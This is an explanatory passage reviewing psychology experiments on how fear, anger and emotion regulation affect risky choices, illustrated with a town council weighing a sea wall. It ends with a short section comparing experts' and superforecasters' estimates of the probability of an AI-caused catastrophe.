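If people choose partly by feeling, they should be more cautious than they expect a stranger to be, because it is hard to feel a stranger's fear. Loewenstein and colleagues asked 115 students to imagine finding out that their taxi driver was drunk, when the only alternative was a five-mile walk. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated their own worry at 3.71 on average and the average student's at 3.16. They also thought they were more likely than the average student to get out of the taxi. But people commonly believe they are more sensible than average, which would explain these answers just as well. That explanation fits less well with an earlier experiment by Eisenberg, Baron and Seligman, in which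 anxious people chose more cautiously than others when choosing for themselves, but not when choosing for someone else.

### Vivid outcomes and probability neglect

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) compared outcomes that arouse strong feelings with sums of money. In one experiment, students chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When either was certain, 70 per cent chose the money, but when they had only a 1 per cent chance of getting either, 65 per cent preferred the kiss. In another experiment, students said how much they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty or a possible electric shock that was painful but not dangerous.

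| Typical payment to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

A 99 per cent chance is 99 times as large as a 1 per cent chance. The students would pay 18 times as much to avoid the larger chance when the outcome was a penalty, but less than one and a half times as much when it was a shock. If avoiding a 99 per cent chance of a shock is worth $10, then on an expected-value calculation avoiding a 1 per cent chance is worth about 10 cents. A strong dislike of shocks would explain either of the students' payments to avoid a shock, but not both.

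In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose in practice, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, and they do so to the same degree whatever the outcome. *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* proposes that this distortion is greater for outcomes that arouse strong feelings.

These experiments were small, and the choices were hypothetical. In 2018 laboratories around the world repeated the choice between the kiss and the money with several thousand people, as part of Many Labs 2, a project to repeat well-known psychology experiments. They did not reproduce the reversal, so the original result deserves little weight. They did not repeat the shock experiment, and other psychologists have found that people choose differently between medical treatments than between sums of money. The general idea may still be right, but the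 effect is probably smaller than the first experiments suggested.

Cass Sunstein, the critic of the precautionary principle, coined the term "probability neglect" for this response. He argued that when a danger arouses strong emotion, people think about how bad the outcome would be and not enough about how likely it is. He worried that governments would respond to such fears with expensive rules against unlikely dangers.

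The sign of probability neglect is that the amount a person will pay to avoid a disaster hardly changes when its probability does. A large payment to avoid a small chance of disaster is not enough to show neglect, because someone who maximises expected utility may pay as much if the disaster is bad enough. Even a payment that hardly changes can be reasonable if she distrusts the stated probability. If the council's engineers announce that the chance of an extreme surge is 0.001, not 0.1, a resident who has seen them make mistakes before may change her mind only a little. The students in the shock experiment had less excuse, since their choice was imaginary and they had no reason to question the probabilities they were given.

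### Fear and anger from elsewhere

A fear of shocks is relevant to a choice about shocks. But if the council met on the evening after a bad motorway crash, its members might vote differently because they were still shaken. Psychologists call an emotion incidental if it comes from something unrelated to the decision. Incidental emotions are useful in experiments because researchers can frighten people without changing the gamble they face.

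In 1983 Eric Johnson and Tversky found that people who had read sad newspaper stories gave higher estimates of unrelated risks, including floods and disease. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, in papers published in 2000 and 2001, reported that not all unpleasant emotions have this effect. Fearful people judged dangers to be greater and made more cautious choices, while angry people were more optimistic and more willing to take risks. They proposed that this was because angry people tend to feel certain about what is happening and in control of it, while frightened people do not.

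Part of their evidence compared people with fearful and angry temperaments, who may also differ in other ways. Some of the choices they gave participants were between a safe option and a risky one with the same expected value. Someone who maximises expected value has no reason to prefer either, so by that standard neither the fearful participants' caution nor the angry participants' boldness was a mistake.

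Lerner later joined a team that tested the effects of anger in a game that rewarded risk-taking. In *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking* (Ferrer, Maclay and colleagues, 2017), people pumped up balloons on a computer screen. Each pump earned five cents, but a player lost all the money from a balloon if it burst before she stopped. Nobody told the players that a balloon was equally likely to burst on any of 64 pumps. Someone who planned to stop after n pumps had a (64 − n)/64 chance of keeping her money, so she would earn the most on average by planning for 32.

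Before playing, some participants wrote about an incident that had made them angry and watched a film clip chosen to provoke anger, while others wrote about an ordinary evening and watched a neutral clip. In the first experiment, the angry participants took more risks. In the second, anger made no difference overall, but angry women took fewer risks than other women. In the third, angry men took more risks than other men. When Ferrer and colleagues pooled the results, they found no reliable effect overall, but among men anger increased risk-taking by about half a standard deviation. The angry men also earned more money. The three experiments were small and produced three different patterns, so they don't strongly support a difference between men and women, even if the pooled figures are statistically significant.

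Masters, Lloyd and Starmer (2024), in *Do emotional carryover effects carry over?*, tested how fear affected the choices of 186 students at the University of Nottingham. Each student watched one of three films: a documentary about the Great Barrier Reef, a scene from the horror film *The Shining*, or news reports from the 1990s about BSE, a cattle disease linked to a fatal brain disease in people. The students then chose between lottery tickets and guaranteed sums of money, which showed how much each ticket was worth to them. Both tickets paid £12 or nothing, one with an even chance of winning and the other with unknown odds. The table compares the average valuations of students who watched the horror scene or the BSE reports with those of students who watched the reef documentary.

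| Change in valuation | Even chance | Unknown odds |
|---|---|---|
| Horror film, everyone | −£0.16 | −£0.42 |
| News reports, everyone | −£0.48 | −£0.59 |
| Horror film, men | −£0.49 | −£0.76 |
| News reports, men | −£0.91 | −£1.18 |
| Horror film, women | +£0.04 | −£0.30 |
| News reports, women | −£0.10 | −£0.11 |

Only four of these twelve differences were statistically significant. The news reports lowered men's valuations of both tickets and the whole group's valuation of the ticket with unknown odds. The horror film lowered men's valuation of the ticket with unknown odds. On average, fewer than 30 men watched each film, so the figures for men are rough.

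It is also unclear whether fear caused the changes. The horror film frightened the students much more than the news reports did, but had less effect on their choices. Among the men, those whose fear rose most did not value the tickets less than the other men did. Lower valuations after the horror film were associated with a loss of calm, pleasant feelings. None of the emotions that Masters and colleagues measured could explain the effect of the news reports. They call this part of their analysis exploratory because the sample was small.

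They also report that two other teams, using different kinds of participants, failed to reproduce a well-known 2015 finding by Cohn and colleagues, which linked fear to caution among investment professionals. One of those teams frightened its participants but saw no difference in their choices. Starmer was also on that team, so its result is not fully independent of the Nottingham study.

Cayton, Runyon and colleagues, in *Manipulating Anger Does Not Affect Risky Decision Making*, tried to make students angry, afraid or sad by having them write about terrorist attacks. They tried to anger another group with political arguments that contradicted the students' views, around the time of the 2016 US presidential election. The 235 participants then played four risk games, including the balloon game, and the groups' choices did not differ significantly. But the students in the two anger groups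 were not reliably angrier than the rest, so the result is weak evidence about how anger affects risky choices.

Anxiety can even make people take more risks. In *Reactive Risk-taking*, Leota (2020) gave some students passages from an advanced statistics textbook, made impossible to follow by removing key phrases. Others read simple passages about why statistics is useful. The first group felt more anxious and, as Leota had predicted before collecting the data, took more risks in the balloon task, pumping about 0.3 of a standard deviation further. He thinks some people escape anxiety by pursuing a goal eagerly, which makes them less sensitive to possible losses. The effect was strongest among students who said they were generally eager for rewards, and absent among those who were least eager. In a second experiment, the eager students also took more risks after writing about something they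 strongly desired, but the group as a whole did not.

Leota's measure of anxiety included confusion and frustration, so some of his students may have been closer to angry than afraid. Even so, these experiments give little reason to expect a council shaken by unrelated news to be reliably more cautious. Some members might become more cautious, others bolder, and many might vote as they would have anyway.

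### The Iowa Gambling Task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that people choose badly without emotion. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, people's bodies learn to react to options that have turned out badly before. When someone considers such an option again, she feels a trace of the same reaction, such as sweating palms. This quickly warns her of the likely consequences, perhaps before she has worked them out.

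Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. A player turns over cards one at a time from any of four decks and tries to win as much play money as possible. Every card from two of the decks pays $100, and every card from the other two pays $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. In the standard version, ten cards from a $100 deck pay $1,000 and cost $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from a $50 deck pay $500 and cost $250, a net gain of $250. The player does not know the payoffs or penalties at the start.

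Healthy people tried all the decks and gradually came to prefer the $50 ones. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also avoided a $100 deck immediately after a penalty. But they went back to it sooner and often went bankrupt, although they wanted to win and seemed to understand the game. Once healthy players had some experience of the decks, they sweated more just before taking a card from a $100 deck, but the patients did not. Damasio concluded that the patients lacked the warning that kept healthy players away from those decks.

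Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the brain damage might have harmed other abilities as well. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah proposed that one of these was the ability to unlearn a preference. The $100 decks have few penalties at the beginning, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the penalties started at once, patients with similar damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients' trouble with the original order may therefore have come from difficulty unlearning a preference rather than from too little fear. In 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more carefully than Bechara's team had, and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. The sweating may therefore have resulted from what players already knew, rather than guiding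 them before they knew it.

The game is also designed to reward caution. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that if the frightening decks had a higher expected value, patients who felt no fear should do better than everyone else. They think fear of losses has had a similar effect outside the laboratory, leading many employees to keep their retirement savings in bonds and miss the much higher long-term returns on shares.

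*Do Emotions Benefit Investment Decisions?* (Hinvest, Alsharman and colleagues, 2021) describes almost exactly that experiment, run by another team. Participants received $20 and had 20 opportunities to stake $1 on an even chance of losing it or winning $2.50. Betting every time had the highest expected value. Patients with frontal damage bet 79 per cent of the time, and healthy people bet 58 per cent of the time. The healthy participants behaved somewhat like Samuelson's colleague, except that they held back even though they knew they would get a series of bets.

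Hinvest and colleagues also measured the sweat reactions of 30 people, most of them students, who divided imaginary money between a share and a bank account in four trading games. If bodily warnings generally helped, stronger reactions before a decision should have gone with better returns. They found a significant relationship only in the game where the share fell and then recovered, and there stronger reactions went with worse returns. This could be because the reactions reflect past losses, since people put off by the fall would miss the recovery. But with so few participants, the result could also be due to chance.

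### A hundred cards or one storm

In the standard Iowa task, the player takes 100 cards and sees the result of each one immediately. If her feelings come to guide her well, it is because she has had many chances to learn from mistakes with minor consequences. But the town may see only one extreme surge in a century. A councillor's dread of the sea may come from a single childhood flood, which is too little experience to make her feelings match the odds.

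Researchers who run these games set the payoffs themselves, so they know which choices are best on average and can call the same caution wise in the Iowa task and costly in the betting game. Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows this. An experiment might show that fear makes people pay more for safety, but not whether the council was paying too much. Of the choices described here, the Nottingham ticket with unknown odds was the closest to deep uncertainty, and its valuations fell most. But even there, the students knew that they would get either £12 or nothing and could not end up worse off.

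The emotions in these experiments were also mild, because researchers may not threaten participants with ruin or death. A mood created by a short film may fade within an hour, while a council may take years to decide whether to build a sea wall. Greater danger might strengthen the effect of fear, or it might make people think harder and check their figures. Laboratory games are poor evidence of which of these happens, and studies of how people behaved after real disasters are more useful.

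### What fear can reveal

Even with higher stakes, these games would differ from choices outside the laboratory. In most of them only money is at stake, so the participants have nothing to discover about what matters. The Dutch philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that outside the laboratory, fear can help people discover what matters. On her view, emotions such as fear, sympathy and indignation are partly judgements of value. How acceptable a danger is depends on its probability and the number of people it might kill, but also on who would suffer, whether they agreed to the risk and whether someone else gets the benefits. People often notice these things through their emotions first. An official who dismisses public fear as a statistical mistake may therefore be ignoring moral information.

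Research on how people rate dangers fits her view. Loewenstein and colleagues describe work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others, who found that people see a hazard as riskier if they feel they can't control it, if it could cause a catastrophe, or if it is new and hard to observe. Measures of dread help predict how risky people consider even a financial investment, after allowing for its probabilities and outcomes. Sunstein could treat this as evidence of bias, while Roeser could reply that people ought to care about control and catastrophe. The ratings can't settle the argument, because they don't show whether people should respond to these features.

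Suppose the lowest street in the town houses tenants who cannot afford to move, and a resident is frightened for them. The council's table includes the damage from an extreme surge, but not the fact that much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision. Once the resident's fear has led the council to notice this, it can give that outcome a worse value or look for a design that protects the street. The council still needs tide records and engineers to estimate the chance of a surge, because her fear does not indicate whether it is 0.1 or 0.001.

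One objection is that fear can express prejudice as easily as insight, and that a frightened person may not know where her fear came from. Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead, but thinks people should correct them by reflecting and by drawing on other emotions, such as sympathy for those whom a precaution would harm. Sunstein puts more trust in cost-benefit analysis, but that also depends on someone noticing all the relevant costs and benefits.

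The council could ask a frightened member to name something about the danger that would also matter to someone unafraid. If she mentions the tenants, her point belongs in the table, but if she can only repeat how terrible a flood would be, she has told the council nothing new. Roeser's defenders might find this test too strict, since people sometimes sense that a plan is unfair well before they can explain why. In that case, the council should give her time to work out what is troubling her before it votes.

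## Laboratory experiments on regulating emotion

The frightened council member might try to calm down while the council waits for her to work out what is troubling her. Psychologists have often found that people who calm themselves take more risks afterwards. That is an improvement if fear had made them too cautious, but people who had simply become bolder would also accept more bad bets. To tell the difference, we need to know which option in each experiment had the higher expected value, and whether regulating emotion made people more likely to choose it.

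Expected value is a fairer standard here than it is for the town. In most of these games, people can win or lose too little to change how much the next dollar matters to them. Even someone with a very risk-averse utility function should then choose almost as if utility were equal to money.

### Reappraisal, distancing and suppression

Mayiwar and Björklund's *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All* (2021) divides reappraisal, or thinking differently about the cause of an emotion, into two tactics. In reinterpretation, a person changes the meaning of the event, as the councillor did when she remembered that the town had no storm warnings at the time of her childhood flood. In distancing, she changes her point of view, perhaps by imagining that she is advising another town or looking back on the decision twenty years later. Distancing seems to take less effort, because she doesn't have to find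 something reassuring about the particular danger.

Suppression means holding back the outward signs of an emotion, as when a frightened councillor keeps her face and voice steady throughout a meeting. In the psychologist James Gross's account, reappraisal acts before the emotion has fully developed, while suppression comes later. According to *A new understanding of the cognitive reappraisal technique*, suppression leaves the feeling unchanged and can increase arousal. That may be too pessimistic, because in the experiment in *The influence of emotion regulation on convergent thinking under different cognitive loads*, people who suppressed their reactions felt better than people who simply watched, though people who reappraised felt better still.

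In most of the experiments below, researchers told people how to manage their emotions, but people may rarely do so on their own. In *Launching reappraisal* (2015), participants could choose whether to reappraise as they looked at each of a series of unpleasant pictures. They did so for only 16 per cent of the pictures, although the researchers had expected them to for most. A council that wanted its members to reappraise would probably have to ask them to.

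### Thinking like a trader

In 2009 Peter Sokol-Hessner, Elizabeth Phelps and colleagues asked people to make many choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble. For some choices, participants had to treat each gamble as if it were the only one. For others, they had to imagine they were professional traders and treat each gamble as one of many in a portfolio.

The researchers wanted to know whether this would reduce loss aversion, which means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. For a gamble with an even chance of gaining G or losing L, they used a formula of this kind:

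value = ½ × G^ρ − ½ × λ × L^ρ

Here ρ measures how quickly extra dollars lose importance, and λ is the weight a person gives to losses compared with gains. If λ is 1, she weighs them equally. If λ is 2 and ρ is 1, losing $10 is as bad for her as gaining $20 is good. Researchers estimate both numbers from the whole pattern of a person's choices.

Suppose someone can either keep what she has or take an even chance of winning $12 or losing $8. The gamble's expected value is 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 8 = $2. If λ is 2 and ρ is 1, the gamble is worth 6 − 8 = −2 to her, and she refuses it. If thinking like a trader lowers her λ to 1.2, it is worth 6 − 4.8 = 1.2, and she accepts, which is the choice that maximizes expected value.

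The table adds a second gamble, with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $11, and a third value of λ.

| Gamble | Expected value | Worth to her if λ = 2 | If λ = 1.2 | If λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win $12 or lose $8 | +2 | −2 | +1.2 | +2.8 |
| Win $10 or lose $11 | −0.5 | −6 | −1.6 | +0.6 |

If her λ falls to 0.8, she will also accept the second gamble, although it loses 50 cents on average. Lowering loss aversion therefore improves choices only until λ reaches 1, because below 1 she gives losses too little weight.

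In the 2009 experiments, people were less loss averse on average when told to think like traders. The researchers also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Participants reacted more strongly to each dollar lost than to each dollar won, and those with a larger difference tended to be more loss averse. The trader instruction also reduced this difference. Because sweating is harder to control than choices, this makes it less likely that participants accepted more gambles only because they guessed what the researchers wanted.

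Sokol-Hessner, Camerer and Phelps (2012), in *Emotion regulation reduces loss aversion and decreases amygdala responses to losses*, repeated the task while scanning people's brains. The amygdala, a small region active in fear and several other emotions, responded more to losses than to gains in people who were more loss averse. Those who reduced their loss aversion most by thinking like traders also had the largest fall in the amygdala's response to losses, but its response to gains did not follow the same pattern. This fits the idea that the instruction made losses less upsetting without dulling people's reactions in general. These correlations between people don't show that the amygdala caused anyone to accept a gamble.

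The effect appeared again in *Change Your Mind… Or Mind Your Change?* (McElvain, 2025), an undergraduate thesis with 65 participants. McElvain had expected people with stronger mental imagery to be more loss averse, because they could picture a loss more vividly, and to benefit more from imagining themselves as traders. Instead, people with strong visual imagery were less loss averse to begin with and changed less, perhaps because they had less loss aversion to reduce. Either way, vivid imagery did not have the effect that research on dread would lead us to expect.

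### Feeling calmer or adding up the bets

The trader instruction encourages people to be less upset by a loss and tells them to consider their gambles together. Considering gambles together can change a choice even if a loss hurts just as much as before.

Samuelson's colleague refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If his λ is 2.5 and ρ is 1, the bet is worth 100 − 125 = −25 to him. If he considers two such bets as a package, he has a one in four chance of winning $400, a one in two chance of winning $100 overall and a one in four chance of losing $200. The package is worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 2.5 × 200 = 100 + 50 − 125 = 25, so he accepts. His λ is still 2.5, but a researcher who saw him take both bets and applied the formula to each one separately would conclude that his λ had fallen below 2.

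The measured fall in λ may therefore come partly from participants adding up the bets. This is sound reasoning in an experiment with many small gambles, as the long-run argument implies, but not for a town that builds one sea wall in a century. Regulating emotion might still make the town's council less upset by losses, but the council would have no series of bets to add up.

Reeck and LaBar (2024), in *Reining in regret*, compared the same two approaches in choices that people might later regret. When participants treated their choices as a portfolio, they reacted less strongly to the results and were less physically aroused, but the regret they expected to feel influenced their choices as much as before.

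This casts some doubt on the assumption that regulation improves choices by reducing emotion. One possible explanation is that expected regret is partly a judgement. Someone may avoid an option because she thinks she would later have good reason to blame herself, and she can still think so when calm. Calmer reactions could still help an investor who would otherwise sell everything after one bad month, but someone choosing only once would mainly gain some peace of mind.

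### Fear and disgust from a film

The trader instruction concerns feelings about the gamble itself. Other experiments have tested whether people can stop an unrelated emotion from affecting a choice. Such tests require the emotion to have an effect, and the experiments with frightening films and news gave mixed results. A 2020 meta-analysis by Wake and colleagues, which Mayiwar and Björklund cite, combined 68 samples with 9,544 people and found that, on average, more fearful people made more cautious choices and judged risks to be greater. The average correlation was 0.22, so differences in fear accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in choices and judgements. The effect varied a great deal between studies, many of which measured people's existing fear instead of inducing it.

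Renata Heilman and colleagues published the best-known test of regulation in 2010. They showed people films that caused fear or disgust and asked some of them to reappraise and others to suppress their reactions. The participants then played the balloon game and the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game. Reappraisal reduced the emotions more effectively than suppression. People who had reappraised took more risks with the balloons and did better in the earlier part of the card game, when players have at most a hunch about which decks are good.

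Using both games was a good idea because they reward different behavior. In the balloon game, the best plan is to aim for half the largest possible number of pumps, and many players stop sooner, so taking more risk usually earns more. In the card game, players do better by giving up the decks with the biggest payments. Someone who had only become bolder would do well in the balloon game but would have no reason to leave those decks sooner. Heilman's results are therefore some of the best evidence that calming down can improve choices as well as make people bolder.

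In a second study, Heilman and colleagues looked at negative emotions that people already had. These emotions also made people more cautious with the balloons, but much less so among those who reappraised without being asked. The second study is closer to ordinary life, but because participants chose whether to reappraise, those who did may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how they played.

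Flores-Torres, Gómez-Pérez and McRae (2022), in *Positive Cognitive Reappraisal Is Beneficial for Women's but Not for Men's IGT Decision-Making*, reported a less encouraging result with the same card game. In their experiment, 38 men and 38 women saw unpleasant pictures while they played. Some only looked at the pictures, and others reappraised them by trying to see something positive in them. Reappraisal made both men and women feel better. In the second half of the game, women who reappraised chose better than women who only looked, but men who reappraised chose worse than men who only looked.

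The women seem to have played better because they felt less negative emotion. The men's feelings improved too, but this had no effect on their play. One possibility is that looking for something positive in a picture distracted the men from the cards, though it is unclear why this would not have distracted the women too. If the researchers divided the participants evenly, each group contained only 19 men and 19 women, so the difference between the sexes needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The experiment shows that an instruction can calm people and still leave some of them with worse results.

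### More caution after regulation

Morawetz, Mohr and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of emotion regulation on risk-taking and decision-related activity*, found that regulating their emotions made people more cautious. They ran the same experiment twice, first with 22 people and then with 29 others in a brain scanner. Before each of 144 investment choices, participants saw a neutral or unpleasant picture for four seconds. With half of the unpleasant pictures, they had to distance themselves, for instance by telling themselves it was only a picture.

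Participants then chose between a guaranteed return of 5 per cent and a risky investment whose past returns they could see. The risky investment had an average return of 5, 7, 9 or 11 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2, 4, 6 or 8 percentage points. At the end, the researchers picked one choice at random and paid the participant according to its result on a €100 investment.

In both samples, people chose the guaranteed return more often after distancing themselves from an unpleasant picture than after just looking at one. The differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation in the first sample and a sixth in the second. People were also more cautious after distancing than after neutral pictures in the first sample, but there was no significant difference in the second.

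Morawetz and colleagues suggest that the effort of controlling an emotion carried over into the choice and helped people resist the temptation to gamble. But the risky investment's expected return equalled the guaranteed return in a quarter of the combinations and was higher in the rest. For example, an investment with an average return of 7 per cent and a standard deviation of 8 would pay €7 on average, compared with a guaranteed €5, and have about a 19 per cent chance of losing money. Someone maximising expected value would never have had a reason to prefer the guaranteed return, so by that standard regulation made choices slightly worse.

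Several differences could explain why these results conflict with the trader experiments. In these experiments, the emotion came from a picture unrelated to the investment, and participants did not see the result of each choice. The instruction to think like a trader also encourages people to take good gambles, but the instruction to remember that a photograph isn't real gives no guidance about gambling. These explanations work less well for Heilman's experiments, where the emotions were also unrelated to the choice, although people there may also have been regulating their reactions to burst balloons and penalty cards.

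People can also use reappraisal deliberately to make themselves more careful. *Follow the heart or the head?* describes an experiment in which people prepared for a choice by telling themselves either that it was very important or that it hardly mattered. They took fewer risks after emphasising its importance and more after playing it down. Changing the expected value of the gambles also affected how often people took them.

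An instruction that can make people either more or less willing to take risks does not by itself bring their choices closer to expected value. Reminding a council's members that each investment is a small part of the budget may help if they tend to refuse good investments, but if they tend to approve bad ones, they would do better to dwell on what a failure would mean. Choosing the right instruction requires knowing which mistake the council is making, and under deep uncertainty its members often disagree about this.

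### Distance and gut feeling

Mayiwar and Björklund tested distancing in three studies with a total of 1,483 people. They published their hypotheses and plans before collecting the data, which made it harder to search for patterns afterwards. In the first study, people answered questions about how much they worried, how easily they became angry and how often they took a distant view of bad events. They then chose between options for situations such as a company in trouble that might dismiss 6,000 workers. One option would save 2,000 jobs for certain. The other had a one in three chance of saving all 6,000 and a two in three chance of saving none.

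Among people who rarely used distancing, the more fearful ones preferred the safe plans and the angrier ones preferred the risky plans. Among people who often used it, the more fearful ones took more risk. In the second study, the researchers told people to imagine the situations as near or distant, and found the same pattern for fear but not for anger.

When fearful people used distancing, they were more willing to take risks than others. This suggests that distancing did more than stop fear from affecting the choice, since that alone would have led them to choose like everyone else. We also can't say whether they chose better, because both plans in the example save 2,000 jobs in expectation. Mayiwar and Björklund similarly write that their research can't show whether taking risks is good or bad.

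The third study was the strictest test of cause and effect. Participants thought about something in their lives that was making them afraid or angry, either from close up or from a distance. Neither the emotion nor the distancing had the predicted effect on their later choices. In an additional analysis, people who took the distant view gave more optimistic estimates of risk, apparently because they were less afraid. But a more optimistic estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. If a councillor lowers her estimate of the probability of an extreme surge from 0.3 to 0.1, she is closer to the truth if the engineers' figure of 0.1 is right, but further from it if the third group's figure of 0.5 is.

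In *Emotion Regulation via Self-Distancing*, Mayiwar (2023) combined these studies with later experiments and concluded that people who think about emotional problems from a distance rely less on gut feeling and analyse information more. This could help a council whose members have good figures but are too upset to use them. If the figures are poor, or the table leaves out an important danger, careful analysis may just make members more confident in the wrong answer.

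### People who reappraise by habit

Some people regularly reappraise without being asked. According to *Why Do We Take Risks?*, the evidence on whether they take more risks is unsettled. In 2013 Angelo Panno and colleagues studied this with the Columbia Card Task, in which players turn over cards that mostly win points, though a few lose a lot of them. *Heightened aversion to risk and loss in depressed patients* reports that in their study, people who tended to reappraise took more risks and people who tended to suppress took fewer.

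The habitual reappraisers also changed their choices less when the chance of drawing a bad card rose or the loss became larger. Someone maximising expected value would turn over fewer cards in either case. So even if these players took a sensible amount of risk on average, they probably took too little in the safer rounds or too much in the dangerous ones. People overcome by fear can ignore probability, as in the experiment with electric shocks, but this result suggests that calm people may ignore it too.

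Other research links reappraisal to better choices. Morawetz and colleagues mention a study of financial traders in which those who reappraised more often performed better. *The role of the ventral striatum* found that people who reappraised more were less impulsive when choosing between an immediate reward and a larger, later one. Something else about these people could explain either result, or cause and effect could run the other way. For instance, a trader who is making money has fewer upsetting losses and may find it easier to take them calmly.

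In *Heightened aversion to risk and loss in depressed patients*, depressed patients who suppressed their emotions more were also more averse to losses. Suppression might make losses feel worse, or people who feel losses strongly might have more to suppress. Comparing people's habits cannot separate these explanations, but an experiment could, by assigning some people to suppress their emotions and others not to.

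### Intolerance of uncertainty

Some people find uncertainty itself hard to bear, a trait psychologists call intolerance of uncertainty. They measure it with questionnaires and regard it as one of the main sources of chronic worry. A resident with a strong intolerance of uncertainty might check the tide forecast every hour in summer and repeatedly ask her neighbours whether the wall will hold. Each reassurance helps briefly before another doubt occurs to her.

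Intolerance of uncertainty differs from ambiguity aversion. Someone who only dislikes unknown odds may be content once she learns that the chance of a surge is exactly 1 in 1,000, but someone who can't tolerate uncertainty may still be distressed because a surge remains possible. She might pay far too much to eliminate a small remaining risk, and might even prefer a bad result now to a wait that will probably end well.

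*Trait Intolerance of Uncertainty Is Associated with Decreased Reappraisal Capacity* distinguishes how well people can reappraise when asked from how often they do it in daily life. Researchers usually measure this ability by comparing how people feel about unpleasant pictures when they react naturally and when they reappraise. People who were less tolerant of uncertainty were less able to reappraise and more inclined to suppress their emotions. If this finding holds, the people who might benefit most from reappraisal find it hardest, and advice to "look at it differently" may not be enough for them.

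The psychologist Michel Dugas and colleagues in Quebec developed a form of cognitive behavioural therapy that targets intolerance of uncertainty. Patients learn to notice how they use worrying, checking and reassurance to try to feel certain, then practise leaving small things uncertain. For example, a patient might write down what she fears will happen if she sends an email without rereading it, send it, and later compare her prediction with the result. Therapists also help patients question whether worry is as useful as they think, and work on problems they can solve.

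Trials of this therapy have mainly measured worry, anxiety and whether patients still met the criteria for an anxiety disorder. These measures suit people seeking relief, but they don't show whether patients made better decisions about danger. Researchers could test this by asking patients, before and after treatment, how much they would pay to avoid losses of different sizes and probabilities. If the therapy improved their decisions, the amounts they give should follow the probabilities more closely afterwards.

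There is also reason to doubt that the same lesson would work for rare disasters. A patient who sends fifty unchecked emails without trouble learns something about the risk of sending them, but a town that goes ten years without an extreme surge learns very little about the risk of one. Ten quiet years have a probability of about 90 per cent if the chance of a surge is 1 per cent a year, and about 99 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Because a quiet decade is likely in either case, it hardly helps the town decide which figure is right.

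### Correcting an error or removing a warning

The reason to calm down is clearest when the emotion has nothing to do with the choice. If the council meets after a motorway crash to decide how high to build a sea wall, its members' feelings about the crash are irrelevant to the decision. They lose no information by waiting a day or thinking about the crash with detachment, though Morawetz's results suggest that this may not return their choices to what they would have been without the emotion.

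Deciding what to do about fear of the sea itself is harder. One way to check whether calming down has helped is to see if a person now responds better to probability. Suppose a flood would cost the town 100 million. Preventing it is worth 10 million in expectation if its probability is 0.1, and 0.1 million if its probability is 0.001. A frightened councillor would pay 12 million in the first case and 8 million in the second. If she would pay 10 million and 1 million after reappraisal, she has become much more sensitive to the odds. But if she would pay 6 million and 4 million, she has only halved both amounts, and would now spend too little on the likely flood and still far too much on the unlikely one.

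Research on gambling shows how a calming thought can do harm. According to the review *Assessment of Cognitive Emotion Regulation in Gambling Disorder*, people with a gambling disorder generally reappraise less than other people, and those who reappraise more tend to have milder problems. But putting things into perspective, which usually helps people cope, was associated with more severe gambling and more distorted beliefs about it. These are correlations, and heavy gamblers may simply have more losses to console themselves about. Still, putting losses into perspective could keep someone playing. A person who bets $10 on red at a roulette wheel with 37 pockets loses an average of 27 cents. If she tells herself that one loss is nothing over a thousand bets, she overlooks an expected total loss of about $270. Thinking like a trader makes a series of bets easier to accept, whether the bets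 are good or bad.

Taking a trader's perspective can also mislead someone who might not survive the loss. A trader can shrug off a bad day because she will be back at work tomorrow. But if losing 110 million would bankrupt the town, later decisions cannot make up for it, and a councillor who weights that loss heavily may be judging the stakes accurately. She would look loss averse in the formula for λ, although the extra weight would belong in the town's utilities.

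Finally, fear may be the only reason the frightened council member asks about the river behind the barrier. The trader experiments could not have revealed this use of fear, because the researchers had already listed every gain and loss. The council's table may be incomplete, so she would do well to write down exactly what she fears will happen before she tries to calm herself. The engineers can then look into it even if it no longer worries her the next morning.

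## Expert estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

Engineers can check a councillor's fear that the river will flood against maps and records of past floods. No such records exist for human extinction caused by AI, because nothing like it has happened. Someone who fears it can often find nothing better than an expert's estimate of its probability, known informally as p(doom). Jones's spending model depends heavily on such an estimate.

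### How far the estimates disagree

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months estimating dangers to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, summarise the answers on human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

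| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The organisers reported that few people changed their minds, although they had offered money for persuading others.

These differences are large enough to change a decision. If the risk were spread evenly to 2100, the experts' median would be about 0.4 per cent a decade and the superforecasters' about 0.05 per cent. With Jones's other baseline values, society should spend something on safety if the experts' figure is right and nothing if the superforecasters' is.

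The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) reports that the sceptical group put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.001 and the concerned group put it at 0.25, which is 250 times higher. After long discussion, the medians were 0.0012 and 0.20, so the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times higher.

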